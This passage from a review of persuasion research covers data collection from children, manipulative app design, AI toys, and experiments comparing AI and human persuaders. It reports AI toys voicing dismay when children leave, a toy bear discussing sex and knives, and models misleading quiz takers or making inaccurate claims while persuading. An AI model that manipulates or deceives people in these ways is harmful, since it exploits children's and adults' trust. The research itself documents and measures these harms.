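Nearly all the examples came from well-known brands, so they don't show how common the practices were. Montgomery and Pasnik also cite a survey in which most children said they trusted their computers more than their parents. The publisher of that result, an online children's service, isn't an ideal source for it.

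KidsCom, a website for children aged 4 to 15, received the closest scrutiny. The center complained about it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, whose staff replied in a public letter. According to the FTC (1997), children had to complete a survey before they could use most of the site. The survey asked for their name, sex, birthday, email address, home address, school grade and number of family members. Children could then answer more questions about products they liked to earn "KidsKash" points, which they exchanged for prizes.

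FTC staff concluded that KidsCom had probably broken the law in three ways, two of which involved personal data. The site told children that their answers would earn points but did not tell them that companies would use the answers for market research, which staff considered deceptive. Its pen-pal program gave children's first names, ages, email addresses and interests to other registered users without adequate notice to parents. Staff considered this unfair because an adult could have posed as a child to contact children. Their third objection was that the site presented manufacturers' product information as independent endorsements. Staff recommended no enforcement action, partly because KidsCom had changed its practices and had begun requiring a parent's signed permission, by fax or post, before it released pen-pal details.

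The letter supported only part of the center's case. Montgomery and Pasnik had presented KidsCom as an example of covert tracking and quoted its owner's boast that it could follow every page a user selected. FTC staff found that the site used no cookies, kept no log of a particular computer's clicks and didn't tailor adverts to individual children. They also found no evidence that it had released identifiable information for marketing.

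KidsCom was unusual mainly in the attention it received. The FTC (1998) told Congress that 89% of the 212 children's websites it surveyed collected personal information from children, and that only 1% got a parent's permission first. According to the FTC's *Protection of Children's Privacy on the World Wide Web* (1998), 23% told children to ask a parent and 7% said they would notify parents. One site asked children whether they had received stocks or savings bonds as gifts and whether their parents owned mutual funds. It apparently entered them in a contest in return, and it published the winners' full names, ages, cities and zip codes. Four months after the FTC reported the survey, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires parental consent for much of this collection.

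### From a question to an answer

A character can give a child a reason to answer questions that is unrelated to the company's reason for asking them. In the Gotham Census, the child answers to help Commissioner Gordon, and refusing would mean letting him down, while the film's marketers want to know about video sales. A child who understood this could still choose to answer, but the story makes it harder for children to realize they have a choice.

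A site can get personal data from children without using a story, by blocking their progress until they answer. KidsCom put its compulsory questions before the games, so a child who refused could not play. The child could go elsewhere or type a false name, but a seven-year-old who sees no danger in the question has little reason to do either. Answering also does the child no immediate harm, and any later harm would probably come after the child had forgotten the form.

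Modern products can require users to grant a permission instead of filling in a form. In 2025, the FTC alleged that the robot-toy maker Apitor required Android users to turn on location sharing before they could control their robots through its app. The FTC also alleged that code from another company then collected children's locations without their parents' consent.

Points and prizes make giving information feel like part of the game. KidsCom gave children points for each survey, so a child who wanted a bigger prize had to answer more questions. Some newer apps reward children for sharing their progress on social media. Meyer, Adkins and colleagues (2019) found in *Advertising in Young Children's Apps* that one app offered a "kid excellence award" that players could claim by pressing a social network button. The child sees the award at once but cannot see how the data is used, and that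 use may never have any noticeable effect.

Some requests are for information about other people. KidsCom asked each child who had referred them to the site, and some apps ask for access to the phone's contacts. A child can't protect a friend's privacy without knowing that the friend might object, and the friend has no chance to refuse. Suppose a child's number is in 20 classmates' phones, and each classmate independently has a 3% chance of sharing their contacts with a game. The chance that the company gets the number is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%, even if the child never installs the game.

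A talking toy can collect personal data through conversation instead of a form. When the child speaks, the toy sends a recording to a server, where software converts it into text and generates a reply. If the reply ends with a question, the child is likely to answer, and the cycle repeats. "What's your dog's name?" is a normal thing to ask someone who has just mentioned a dog. It keeps the conversation going, and the answer adds a fact to the company's records, whether or not anyone designed the question for that purpose. Unlike a form, the conversation has no fixed end, so it can continue for as long as the child wants company.

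### Collection without a question

Apps can also collect data without asking the child anything. Many developers include software development kits in their apps, which are packages of other companies' code that show adverts or measure how people use an app. This code can send information to those companies while the child plays.

Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, tested 5,855 popular free Android apps from Google's program for family apps. They modified the phones' operating system to record when an app accessed protected data, and monitored what each app sent over the internet. In place of a child, a program tapped and swiped at random in each app for ten minutes. The researchers reasoned that if random tapping could trigger data collection, a child could too, so the app could not have obtained a parent's verified consent.

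The study found that 73% of the apps transmitted sensitive data, mostly identifiers, such as serial numbers, that let companies recognise the same device again. More revealing data was much rarer: 256 apps collected the device's location or enough information to infer it, 107 sent its owner's email address, and 10 sent a phone number. Some of the apps that transmitted data may have complied with COPPA, which allows some uses of identifiers without consent. However, about 19% of the apps sent identifiers to companies whose terms prohibited the use of their code in children's apps.

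Some of this may have been carelessness. Facebook's code, for instance, let developers mark an app as being for children, which should restrict how the company used the data. Of the 1,280 apps that used the code, only 75 were consistently marked this way. One developer marked one of its princess games as being for children and another as not.

The test program waited 30 seconds after opening each app before touching the screen. Among apps that transmitted personal data, 87% had at least one version that began sending it before the first tap. Sending data this way is not persuasion or data elicitation, because nobody has asked the child for anything. Teaching children to refuse requests can't prevent it, and a parent watching the screen would see nothing unusual.

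The two methods can still support each other. When a character persuades a child to play longer, the embedded code has more behaviour to record. A child who enters a name or an email address may also let a company connect that behaviour to a person.

### Why children agree

Meyer and colleagues summarise earlier research in which children younger than about six to eight could not distinguish advertising from the content around it. They add that children under eight are often unaware that an advert is influencing what they want. Children probably find it even harder to recognise a persuasive request for data. To recognise the Gotham Census as one, a child would have to realise that adults wrote Commissioner Gordon's words, wanted something from the answers, and would use them outside the game.

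Children also become attached to characters, a one-sided bond that psychologists call a parasocial relationship. According to Meyer and colleagues, children trust familiar characters, pay more attention to them and learn better from them. These effects are useful when a character teaches counting, but they could also help the character sell things or collect information. US television rules have long banned "host selling", in which a program's characters advertise products to its viewers.

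Much of this evidence comes from television, where a character can't reply to a child or block the next scene. Interactive characters probably have stronger effects, but that is an inference. Age also doesn't fully explain why these tactics work. The adults who talked to the companion chatbot Jessie recognised its farewell tactics as manipulative and often answered anyway. A child who learns to recognise a tactic may still find it hard to resist.

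In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) tested whether robots could influence what children say. They adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people hear others give the same wrong answer and then judge which of three lines matches another line. The right answer is obvious, so people who repeat the wrong one are probably going along with the group.

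In the adult experiment, 60 people did the task either alone, with three human actors, or with three small humanoid robots. The humans and robots gave wrong answers on 12 of the 18 trials. On those trials, adults made significantly more mistakes with the humans than alone, but not with the robots.

The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. On the 12 trials where the robots gave wrong answers, the children with robots made significantly more mistakes than those who worked alone, and 74% of those mistakes matched the robots' answer. They did no worse on the other six trials, so the robots weren't merely distracting them.

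In an experiment by Vollmer and colleagues, children agreed aloud with a false claim when a group of robots made it. The experiment did not establish that they believed the robots, so Bielefeld University (2018) went too far in announcing that children "adopt a false claim" in this situation. The children may also have thought that the adult running the test wanted them to agree. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that it would still be a form of peer pressure, since robots in real life will also belong to someone.

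The study had no group of children who sat with other children, so it can't show whether robots influence children as much as friends do. It also analysed adults and children as two separate, small experiments, which give weaker evidence of an age difference than a direct comparison would. Naming a line is also very different from giving out a home address. Still, three robots that had no relationship with the children led them to change their answers to an easy question, and many commercial toys have months to build a relationship first.

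### What researchers found in young children's apps

Researchers know more about what apps present to children than about how children respond. In a study by Meyer and colleagues, researchers played 135 apps and recorded every form of advertising. Of these apps, 39 came from a study of the devices used by families with children aged one to five, and 96 came from the most downloaded apps for ages five and under on Google Play.

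The researchers found advertising in 95% of the apps, including 88% of those that cost money. They counted an app based on a commercial character as advertising, which raises the total. Such characters appeared in 48% of apps according to the detailed results, though the abstract gives 42%. More intrusive forms included video adverts that interrupted play, found in 35% of apps, and adverts disguised as part of the game, found in 7%, such as a present that dropped from the ceiling and led to a video.

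Several characters pressured players. In a Strawberry Shortcake baking game, the main character praised the tools that cost money. The free wooden knife took many strokes to cut a cake, while the paid metal one cut it in a single swipe. After a few levels, players could not complete orders without buying something, and the character commented on the order they had failed to fill.

Requests for data were less common. Prompts to share on social media appeared in 14% of the apps, and prompts to rate the app in 28%. Eleven apps requested access to the microphone, nine to the camera and six to the device's location. Four apps clearly aimed at children, including two *Masha and the Bear* games, requested access to contacts. These requests usually appeared during installation in a standard box that didn't specifically ask for a parent's consent. A parent may well have been holding the phone at that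 moment, so the counts don't show how often a child granted permission.

Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues (2022) examined pressure more closely in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children*. They studied 160 children aged three to five who had their own phones or tablets. They used the devices' records to identify up to three of each child's most-used apps, 133 different apps in all. Two trained adults played each app for 10 to 15 minutes and checked for 11 manipulative features.

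The table gives the percentage of apps with each of the main features and the percentage of children who had the feature in at least one of their most-used apps.

| Feature | Apps, to prolong play | Children, to prolong play | Apps, to encourage purchases | Children, to encourage purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from a character | 25 | 71 | 19 | 66 |
| Time pressure | 17 | 64 | 11 | 20 |
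| Obstacles to leaving or refusing | 46 | 91 | 37 | 39 |
| Lures such as trophies and sparkling buttons | 45 | 93 | 46 | 43 |

The character in *Kick the Buddy* tells players on the shop page, "Don't just stand there, buy something!" *Todo Math* shows a character with a large tear in its eye while offering a free trial of the paid version. If a player stays away from *Blockcraft 3D*, the game sends a notification that people are protesting against the player's absence.

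Only 20% of the apps had none of the 11 features, and nearly 99% of the children used at least one app that had some. Characters encouraged purchases in 19% of apps, but 66% of children used at least one of those apps. A few very popular apps can produce such a gap. YouTube Kids was counted as having this feature because characters in some of its videos promoted their own products. The 66% therefore includes every child who had YouTube Kids among their most-used apps, some of whom may never have seen such a video.

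Free apps had a median of three manipulative features and paid apps had one. Children whose parents had not completed a four-year degree used apps with somewhat more of these features than other children did (median scores of 3.7 and 3.0). Apps from the nonprofit PBS KIDS had none apart from autoplay, so keeping young children interested doesn't seem to require them. But PBS KIDS doesn't depend on in-app purchases, and a commercial developer would have to replace that income.

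Radesky and colleagues found that characters, obstacles and rewards are common in the apps that small children use most, where they serve mainly to prolong play and sell things. A developer could use the same features to ask for a name or an email address, but the researchers did not count requests for personal data. They also did not observe how children respond to these features as they play, and they call for research on this.

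### AI toys and chatbots

My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected doll that answered children's questions, was a commercial version of the 1998 doll and was sold long before current language models existed. In a 2016 complaint to the FTC, privacy and consumer groups alleged that its app asked for the child's name, parents' names, school and home town, and that the doll recorded conversations without proper parental consent. The groups included the Center for Digital Democracy, the successor to the organisation that had investigated KidsCom. In 2017, Germany's telecommunications regulator banned the doll as a concealed surveillance device.

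Cayla had a limited range of responses, but newer toys use language models and can discuss almost anything. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several of them for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. The report's most publicised finding was that a teddy bear called Kumma discussed sexual topics and told testers where to find knives. Its maker then suspended sales. Some toys also expressed dismay when testers said they had to leave, much like the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited. The group warned that such toys can record a child's voice and, in some cases, scan the child's face.

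Adults ran these tests on a handful of toys, looking for problems. This is a good way to find out what a toy can do, but it can't show how often a toy does it with a child, or whether a four-year-old stays longer because the toy sounds disappointed.

A security failure in 2026 showed how much information such conversations can produce. WIRED reported in January that two researchers had gained access to about 50,000 chat transcripts from Bondu's AI stuffed toys by logging in to a web portal with a Google account. The records included children's names and birth dates, and much of the information came from ordinary play. Bondu closed the gap after the researchers contacted the company, and said it had found no evidence that anyone else had gained access.

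Older children also confide in chatbots not necessarily designed for them. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews children's media, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72% had tried an AI companion, and about a quarter of those users had shared personal information such as their real name or location. The survey doesn't show whether the chatbots had asked for it. To learn how much a chatbot's questions add to what teenagers would share anyway, researchers would have to compare versions that ask personal questions with versions that don't.

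### Epic Games, Sendit and other cases

Enforcement cases provide details that researchers can't get by playing an app, because investigators can demand a company's internal records. But a complaint presents one side's allegations, and companies often settle without admitting them.

The largest case concerned *Fortnite*, a multiplayer shooting game. In December 2022, its maker, Epic Games, agreed to pay $520 million to settle two FTC complaints, including a $275 million penalty in the privacy case. The privacy complaint alleged that Epic had collected personal information from children under 13 without their parents' consent and had made parents take unreasonable steps to have it deleted. It also alleged that Epic left voice and text chat on by default, which put children in contact with strangers, some of whom bullied or harassed them.

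The other $245 million was for refunds. The FTC alleged that *Fortnite*'s confusing and inconsistent buttons led players to buy items by accident, for example while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. It also said that Epic had locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. The interface tricks in this case obtained money rather than data, while the chat setting in the privacy case worked by default, without persuading anyone. News coverage often treats the two cases together, as a $520 million penalty for dark patterns.

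Persuasion was more central to the case of Sendit, an app that lets people invite anonymous messages from their social media followers. In September 2025, the US government sued its operator, Iconic Hearts, and the company's chief executive. According to the complaint, the app collected phone numbers, birth dates, photos and social media usernames from children under 13 without telling their parents or getting their consent, even though many users had said they were under 13.

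The complaint also alleges that Sendit wrote some of the anonymous messages itself. A user might receive a provocative question about sex or drugs that seemed to come from someone they knew. The app then offered a paid membership that would supposedly reveal the sender. If the allegations are true, Sendit used fake messages to make users curious, then charged them to identify senders who did not exist. The tactic resembles the chatbot farewell that promises "one more thing", but a 12-year-old who thinks a classmate has asked the question will find it much harder to ignore.

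Other cases have concerned data collected without users' knowledge. Reyes and colleagues note that in 2016 the advertising company InMobi paid about $1 million over claims that it had gathered people's locations, including children's, without proper consent. Apitor's 2025 settlement included a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because the company couldn't afford to pay.

### Evidence of harm

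The clearest evidence is of families losing control over their information. Reyes and colleagues observed children's apps sending data to other companies, and the Bondu researchers could read children's conversations. In both cases the information became available to people the family hadn't knowingly chosen. Someone who values privacy for its own sake can call this a harm even if nothing else happens.

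There is less evidence about the consequences of these requests. In 1998, the FTC told Congress that sexual predators were using online services and bulletin boards to find children, and that some websites published children's email addresses, but it acknowledged that there was "little evidence directly linking commercial data collection to these problems". It argued that collecting data from children was still troubling because it taught them to give personal information to strangers. This prediction about children's habits is plausible, but the FTC offered no study that had tested it.

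Some companies did use the data for marketing. In a case from the same year, the FTC alleged that GeoCities, then one of the most popular websites, had passed members' information to companies that sent them unwanted offers. Thousands of the recipients were children. GeoCities settled the case. Unwanted offers harm children less than contact with a predator would, but they are a much more likely result of a marketing survey.

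Financial losses are easier to document than privacy harms because they leave a record that parents can see, such as an unexpected charge for a *Fortnite* costume. Regulators can also order refunds. A child whose answers went into an advertising profile at age six may never learn that the profile exists, and a refund can't undo the disclosure.

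## Software and human persuaders compared in experiments

Salespeople, fundraisers and friends also repeat requests, wait for a good moment and make people feel guilty. To find out whether software persuades better than people do, researchers have to give both the same task. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, compared Google's Gemini with a set of information cards and had no human persuader, so their experiment can't show whether Gemini persuades better than a person would.

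### What a fair comparison holds equal

The person and the program should have access to the same information, or the experiment partly tests who knows more about the topic. They should also have the same number of turns, because each message is another chance to persuade. Speed matters too, since a program can write 300 words before a person has started typing. The human persuaders also need some skill and an incentive to try, usually money.

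Finally, people should know as much about a software persuader as about a human one. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which software sold loan renewals by phone as well as proficient human callers did. When the software began by disclosing that it was an AI, its success rate fell by 80%.

Testing software and people under equal conditions has a drawback, because speed and knowledge are part of what makes software useful to a persuader. Researchers can slow the program down to test whether it argues better than a person, sentence for sentence, but they need to leave it at full speed to measure what a campaign would gain by using it.

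### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

In the largest direct comparison so far, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

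The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies and did about eight hours of paid research. The top performers won prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also selected the best amateurs from a tournament of 1,154 entrants, and hired professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The table shows how much each group raised agreement compared with the control chat.

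| Persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. No individual in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI average. During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their gain in persuasiveness was small and not statistically significant.

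The researchers then made the AI match the debaters' average message length and response time. The debaters had averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per message, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. With these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Even this comparison wasn't quite equal. The slowed AI's conversations lasted 6.4 turns on average, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, while the published figures imply that the debaters made fewer than five. So each sentence from these models was no more persuasive than one from a well-prepared person, and perhaps slightly less. The debaters, however, couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations,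 but they also slowed the debaters down.

### The number of claims and their accuracy

At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group moved opinions. The relationship is logarithmic, so doubling the number of claims, whether from 5 to 10 or from 20 to 40, is associated with about the same gain in persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

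This doesn't prove that the claims made the AI persuasive, because slowing the AI also changed the length of its messages and the number of claims in them. A cleaner test would hold speed and message length constant and vary only the number of claims.

Whether this kind of persuasion is manipulative also depends on why more claims would help. Each claim might add a little support, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. In both cases the AI engages the person's reasoning, at least if the claims are true. People might also take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them, which is closer to manipulation. The data don't show which of these explanations is correct.

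An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, found the same link between claims and persuasion, though it had no human persuaders. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the instruction to use facts also lowered accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o was given it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help, since a model told to invent information became no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

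People are poor at noticing these errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had made things up. But the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, because some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

Instructing a model to use more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four models the same fact-based instruction and found no overall gain in persuasion. The instruction slightly increased Claude Sonnet 4's effect but reduced GPT-4.1's from 17 percentage points to 13.

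Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with a video of a human advocate. The chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted no more than a minute, whereas the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words and could answer objections. This shows that a conversation with a chatbot can persuade people more than a short advert does, but a conversation with the advocate might also have persuaded them more than the advert did.

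### Earlier models against paid people

Studies of older models found smaller or less consistent advantages over human persuaders. Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), had 820 people debate either each other or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal data about its opponent, the odds of greater agreement were 82% higher than with a human debater. An increase of that size would turn a 50% chance into about 65%. Without the data, the increase was 21% and not statistically significant. Larger studies have since found little benefit from personalisation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some experiments favour AI and others favour people, and attributes much of the variation to context.

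*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer the researchers had assigned, which was wrong about half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same task as the human persuaders. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

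People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82% with Claude and 78% with a human. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55% with Claude and 62% with a human, so Claude's deception lowered it by about twice as much. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 significantly outperformed the earlier human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers.

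The experiment equalised incentives but not speed or length. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude's more frequent use of confident words such as "absolutely" and "completely" also helped. In the 2026 experiments, however, the AI models used fewer such words than the human persuaders and were still more persuasive, which counts against that explanation.

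### Changing an opinion and getting agreement

Most of these experiments measured opinions, but the puzzle game's maker needs only compliance. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tactics that change minds also produce actions. Participants talked with AI models about real petitions, which they could then sign with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, these conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat.

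Giving people facts about the issue was the most effective of eight tactics for changing opinions and the least effective for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16 points, while a combination of all the tactics raised it by 24. Across the eight tactics, the effects on opinions and signatures were not significantly correlated, but with so few tactics and such similar effects on signing, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation. In a further analysis, opinions changed mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. This may explain the difference, since existing supporters needed a request more than an argument.

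The petition study had no human persuader, but the fourth experiment against professionals did. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each tried to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. The canvassers had to type their appeals, which may not be what they do best. The stakes were also very low, and someone who gives away part of a £1 bonus might not agree to a monthly payment.

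*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared compliance with AI and human partners after a week of chatting. In a simulated romance scam limited to platonic conversation, 22 volunteers each chatted with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. They reported more trust in the AI, and 46% (about ten people) followed its suggestion to install a harmless app, compared with 18% (about four) for the human partner. The sample was small, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so practised fraudsters might have done better.

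### How long the effects last

In September 2026, the researchers who had tested the debaters and canvassers asked participants for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. People from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

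The 2025 study found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two studies used different models and participants, but together they suggest that most of the change fades within a year. This fading matters much more to a political party that talks to voters in spring and needs their support in autumn than to the puzzle game's maker, which needs each player to agree only once.

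### Do machines win by tirelessness and timing?

Fogg argued earlier that computers have an advantage because they can keep asking and can be present at the right moment. The advantage found in the recent experiments comes instead from how much software can write in a quarter of an hour, and these experiments barely test Fogg's argument. Most used one short session that participants had chosen to join, and neither side could come back the next day or wait for a better time. Even the week-long scam simulation ended with a single request.

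The quiz results hint that repetition can work against software. On the first question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human persuader's, but this lead shrank by about one point with each further question. Claude became less persuasive, mainly when arguing for wrong answers, while human persuaders did not. People who had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers became less willing to follow its later advice. But each of the ten questions was a new request, and all came in one sitting, so the quiz tested repeated bad advice more than nagging.

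In a debt-collection study by Choi and colleagues, a Chinese lender used both staff and automated callers to ask borrowers for late payments between 2021 and 2023. It randomly assigned some borrowers to receive calls only from staff, and others to receive calls only from the software until staff took over on the sixth day after the due date. By the fifth day, the software had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than staff had. The software was not especially persistent, however, since staff made about 29% more calls on the first day of calling.

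Very small debts stayed with the software. A year later it was still calling these borrowers almost twice a day, while human callers had cut back on slightly larger debts. The software's shortfall shrank from 9 percentage points after a month to 5 after a year, and Choi and colleagues think its persistence may have contributed. This is the best available evidence that tirelessness helps the software, but it still collected less than human callers did.

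A weaker persuader can in principle persuade more people by asking each of them more often. Suppose a human persuader gets a yes to 6% of requests and gives up after three, while a program gets a yes to 3% and asks up to ten times. If earlier refusals make no difference, the human persuades 17% of people (1 − 0.94³) and the program 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

To compare human and software persuaders, researchers could choose one request, such as a small monthly donation, and randomly vary three things: whether a person or a program asks, whether it asks once or up to six times after refusals, and whether the requests arrive at random times or when a model predicts that the recipient is receptive. All eight groups would receive the same wording, so each message would have to state truthfully whether a person or a program sent it; otherwise recipients could not tell the difference. The researchers would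 count donations, cancellations a month later and people who blocked the sender, and would ask separately what people thought of the charity.

This design would show whether repetition and timing work, and whether they work better for software or for people. It wouldn't fully test tirelessness, because it forces people to be as persistent as the program. Two more groups could let the program and the human persuaders decide when to ask and when to stop, with the humans earning money for each donation. If the program then got more donations only because the people gave up sooner, Fogg would be right about persistence.

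### Where people may have the advantage

In the debt-collection study, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to the software than to a person in the first call they answered. Those who promised the software were also 20 points less likely to pay by the end of the day. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding and that breaking it is less unpleasant. Even after a year of calls from staff, borrowers who had first heard from the software had repaid about 1% less of the original debt, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

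The software in that study was primitive by current standards. It followed fixed scripts in an obviously synthetic voice, and its calls were much shorter than those made by people. A modern voice model might hold a borrower's attention longer and get more promises, but it is unclear whether people would feel more bound to keep them.

Physical presence could also help human persuaders. In many of the classic compliance experiments, someone made the request in person, and refusing a student with a collecting tin is more awkward than closing a chat window. Text experiments remove that awkwardness. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, so seeing the speaker's face may not make a large difference.

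The champion debaters also had no reputation with their audience, who didn't know their identities. When a family doctor recommends a vaccine, her patients have a reason to believe her because she has been giving advice for years and they know she will have to answer for it if she misleads them. This also gives her a reason to be careful. A chatbot has nothing of its own to lose, although the company behind it may.

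## Detecting manipulation in interfaces and conversations

The simplest way to find out whether an app manipulates people is to use it and take notes. *Identifying Deceptive Patterns Across Three Age Groups* (Hassan and Assal, 2026) examined 30 Android apps aimed at teenagers, adults or people over 50. One researcher recorded half an hour of using each app, which included creating an account, looking through the settings and doing a typical task, and then reviewed the recording. Nagging appeared in 93% of the apps.

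A half-hour recording can capture a pop-up that returns within the session, but not one that returns two days after a refusal. The method is also slow, since thirty apps took 15 hours of recorded sessions. Only five of the apps were for older adults, and any of the thirty could change with its next update.

### A crawler in 11,000 shops

In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) automated much of this work for shopping websites with a crawler, a program that opens web pages and follows links by itself.

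1. They started with 361,102 popular websites and used software to pick out 19,455 English-language shops.
2. The crawler searched each shop for product pages, which it recognised by their addresses and by an "Add to cart" button. It found 53,180 of them on 11,286 sites.
3. On each product page it imitated a customer. It chose a size or colour, put the product in the cart and tried to reach the checkout. In a test on 100 pages, it got there 66 times.
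4. It split every page into small pieces of visible text, including text that appeared late, such as a running timer. This produced about 13 million pieces, or 1.3 million without duplicates.
5. A clustering algorithm grouped pieces with similar wording into 10,277 clusters. One researcher scanned these and kept 1,768 that might contain dark patterns, which the team then labelled with the help of screenshots.

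The software reduced how much people had to read, but they still decided what counted as a dark pattern. Two researchers labelled the same 200 clusters to check that they agreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.74, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The team found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the shops. The most common were messages about low stock (632), countdown timers (393) and notices about what other customers were doing (313). A countdown is not deceptive if the offer ends when the timer does, so the crawler revisited suspicious sites every four hours for five days. With these repeat visits and other checks, the researchers identified 234 deceptive messages on 183 sites.

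Mathur and colleagues call their total a lower bound, because they analysed only text and only the pages on the way to a purchase. Linda Di Geronimo and colleagues found dark patterns in 95% of the 240 popular mobile apps they examined. Dark patterns may well be more common in apps than on shopping sites, but much of the gap probably comes from the teams' different methods. For example, Mathur's crawler was designed to close pop-ups that blocked its way to the checkout, and nagging isn't among the seven categories of dark pattern it found.

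### Tools that read the screen

A detector that reads only text will miss a pale "Reject" button beside a bright "Accept" button, so *AidUI* (2023) combined wording with icons, colours and layout. About two-thirds of what it flagged was manipulative (precision 0.66), and it found about two-thirds of the manipulative patterns present (recall 0.67).

*Automatically Detecting Online Deceptive Patterns* (Nayak, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoBot, a tool that looks for deceptive patterns on websites in two steps. Vision software first turns a screenshot into a table of buttons and text, with the position, size and colours of each. A language model then reads the table and labels each element. AutoBot scored 0.93 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and the team ran it on more than 11,000 websites.

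They separated the steps because general-purpose models made mistakes when given screenshots directly. GPT-4.5, for instance, wrongly rated a "Reject All" button as less prominent than its neighbour. DPGuard, the tool from *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns* (2025), relies on such models and scored only 0.35 when Nayak and colleagues tested it on websites. That result comes from the makers of a rival tool, and newer models may interpret screenshots more accurately. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because each team tends to choose its own screenshots and categories.

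A language model that controls a browser can also click through a process. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, had an agent based on GPT-5 visit the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, and try to find out how a Californian could request a copy of their data. The agent stopped before submitting any request.

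On 100 sites that people had also examined, the agent's labels were right 86.7% of the time, with 88% precision and 74.4% recall. It did very well when the evidence was on one screen, finding 91% of cases where a site added needless steps. It found only 40.5% of cases of hidden information, which often required it to open collapsed sections or notice disguised links. Worked examples helped far more than telling the model that it was an auditor, which made it find more patterns but also raise more false alarms.

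These figures somewhat overstate the agent's performance. They leave out the 13% of sites where the agent didn't finish, often because of browser crashes or tests designed to keep bots out. Sun and colleagues counted it as a technical failure when the agent couldn't find the request form, although a form that nobody can find may be the worst dark pattern. They also drew some of the worked examples from the 100 sites they used to measure accuracy. The human labels were uncertain too, since two annotators began with a kappa of only 0.52 and reached 0.74 after discussing their disagreements.

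### Why a screenshot can't show nagging

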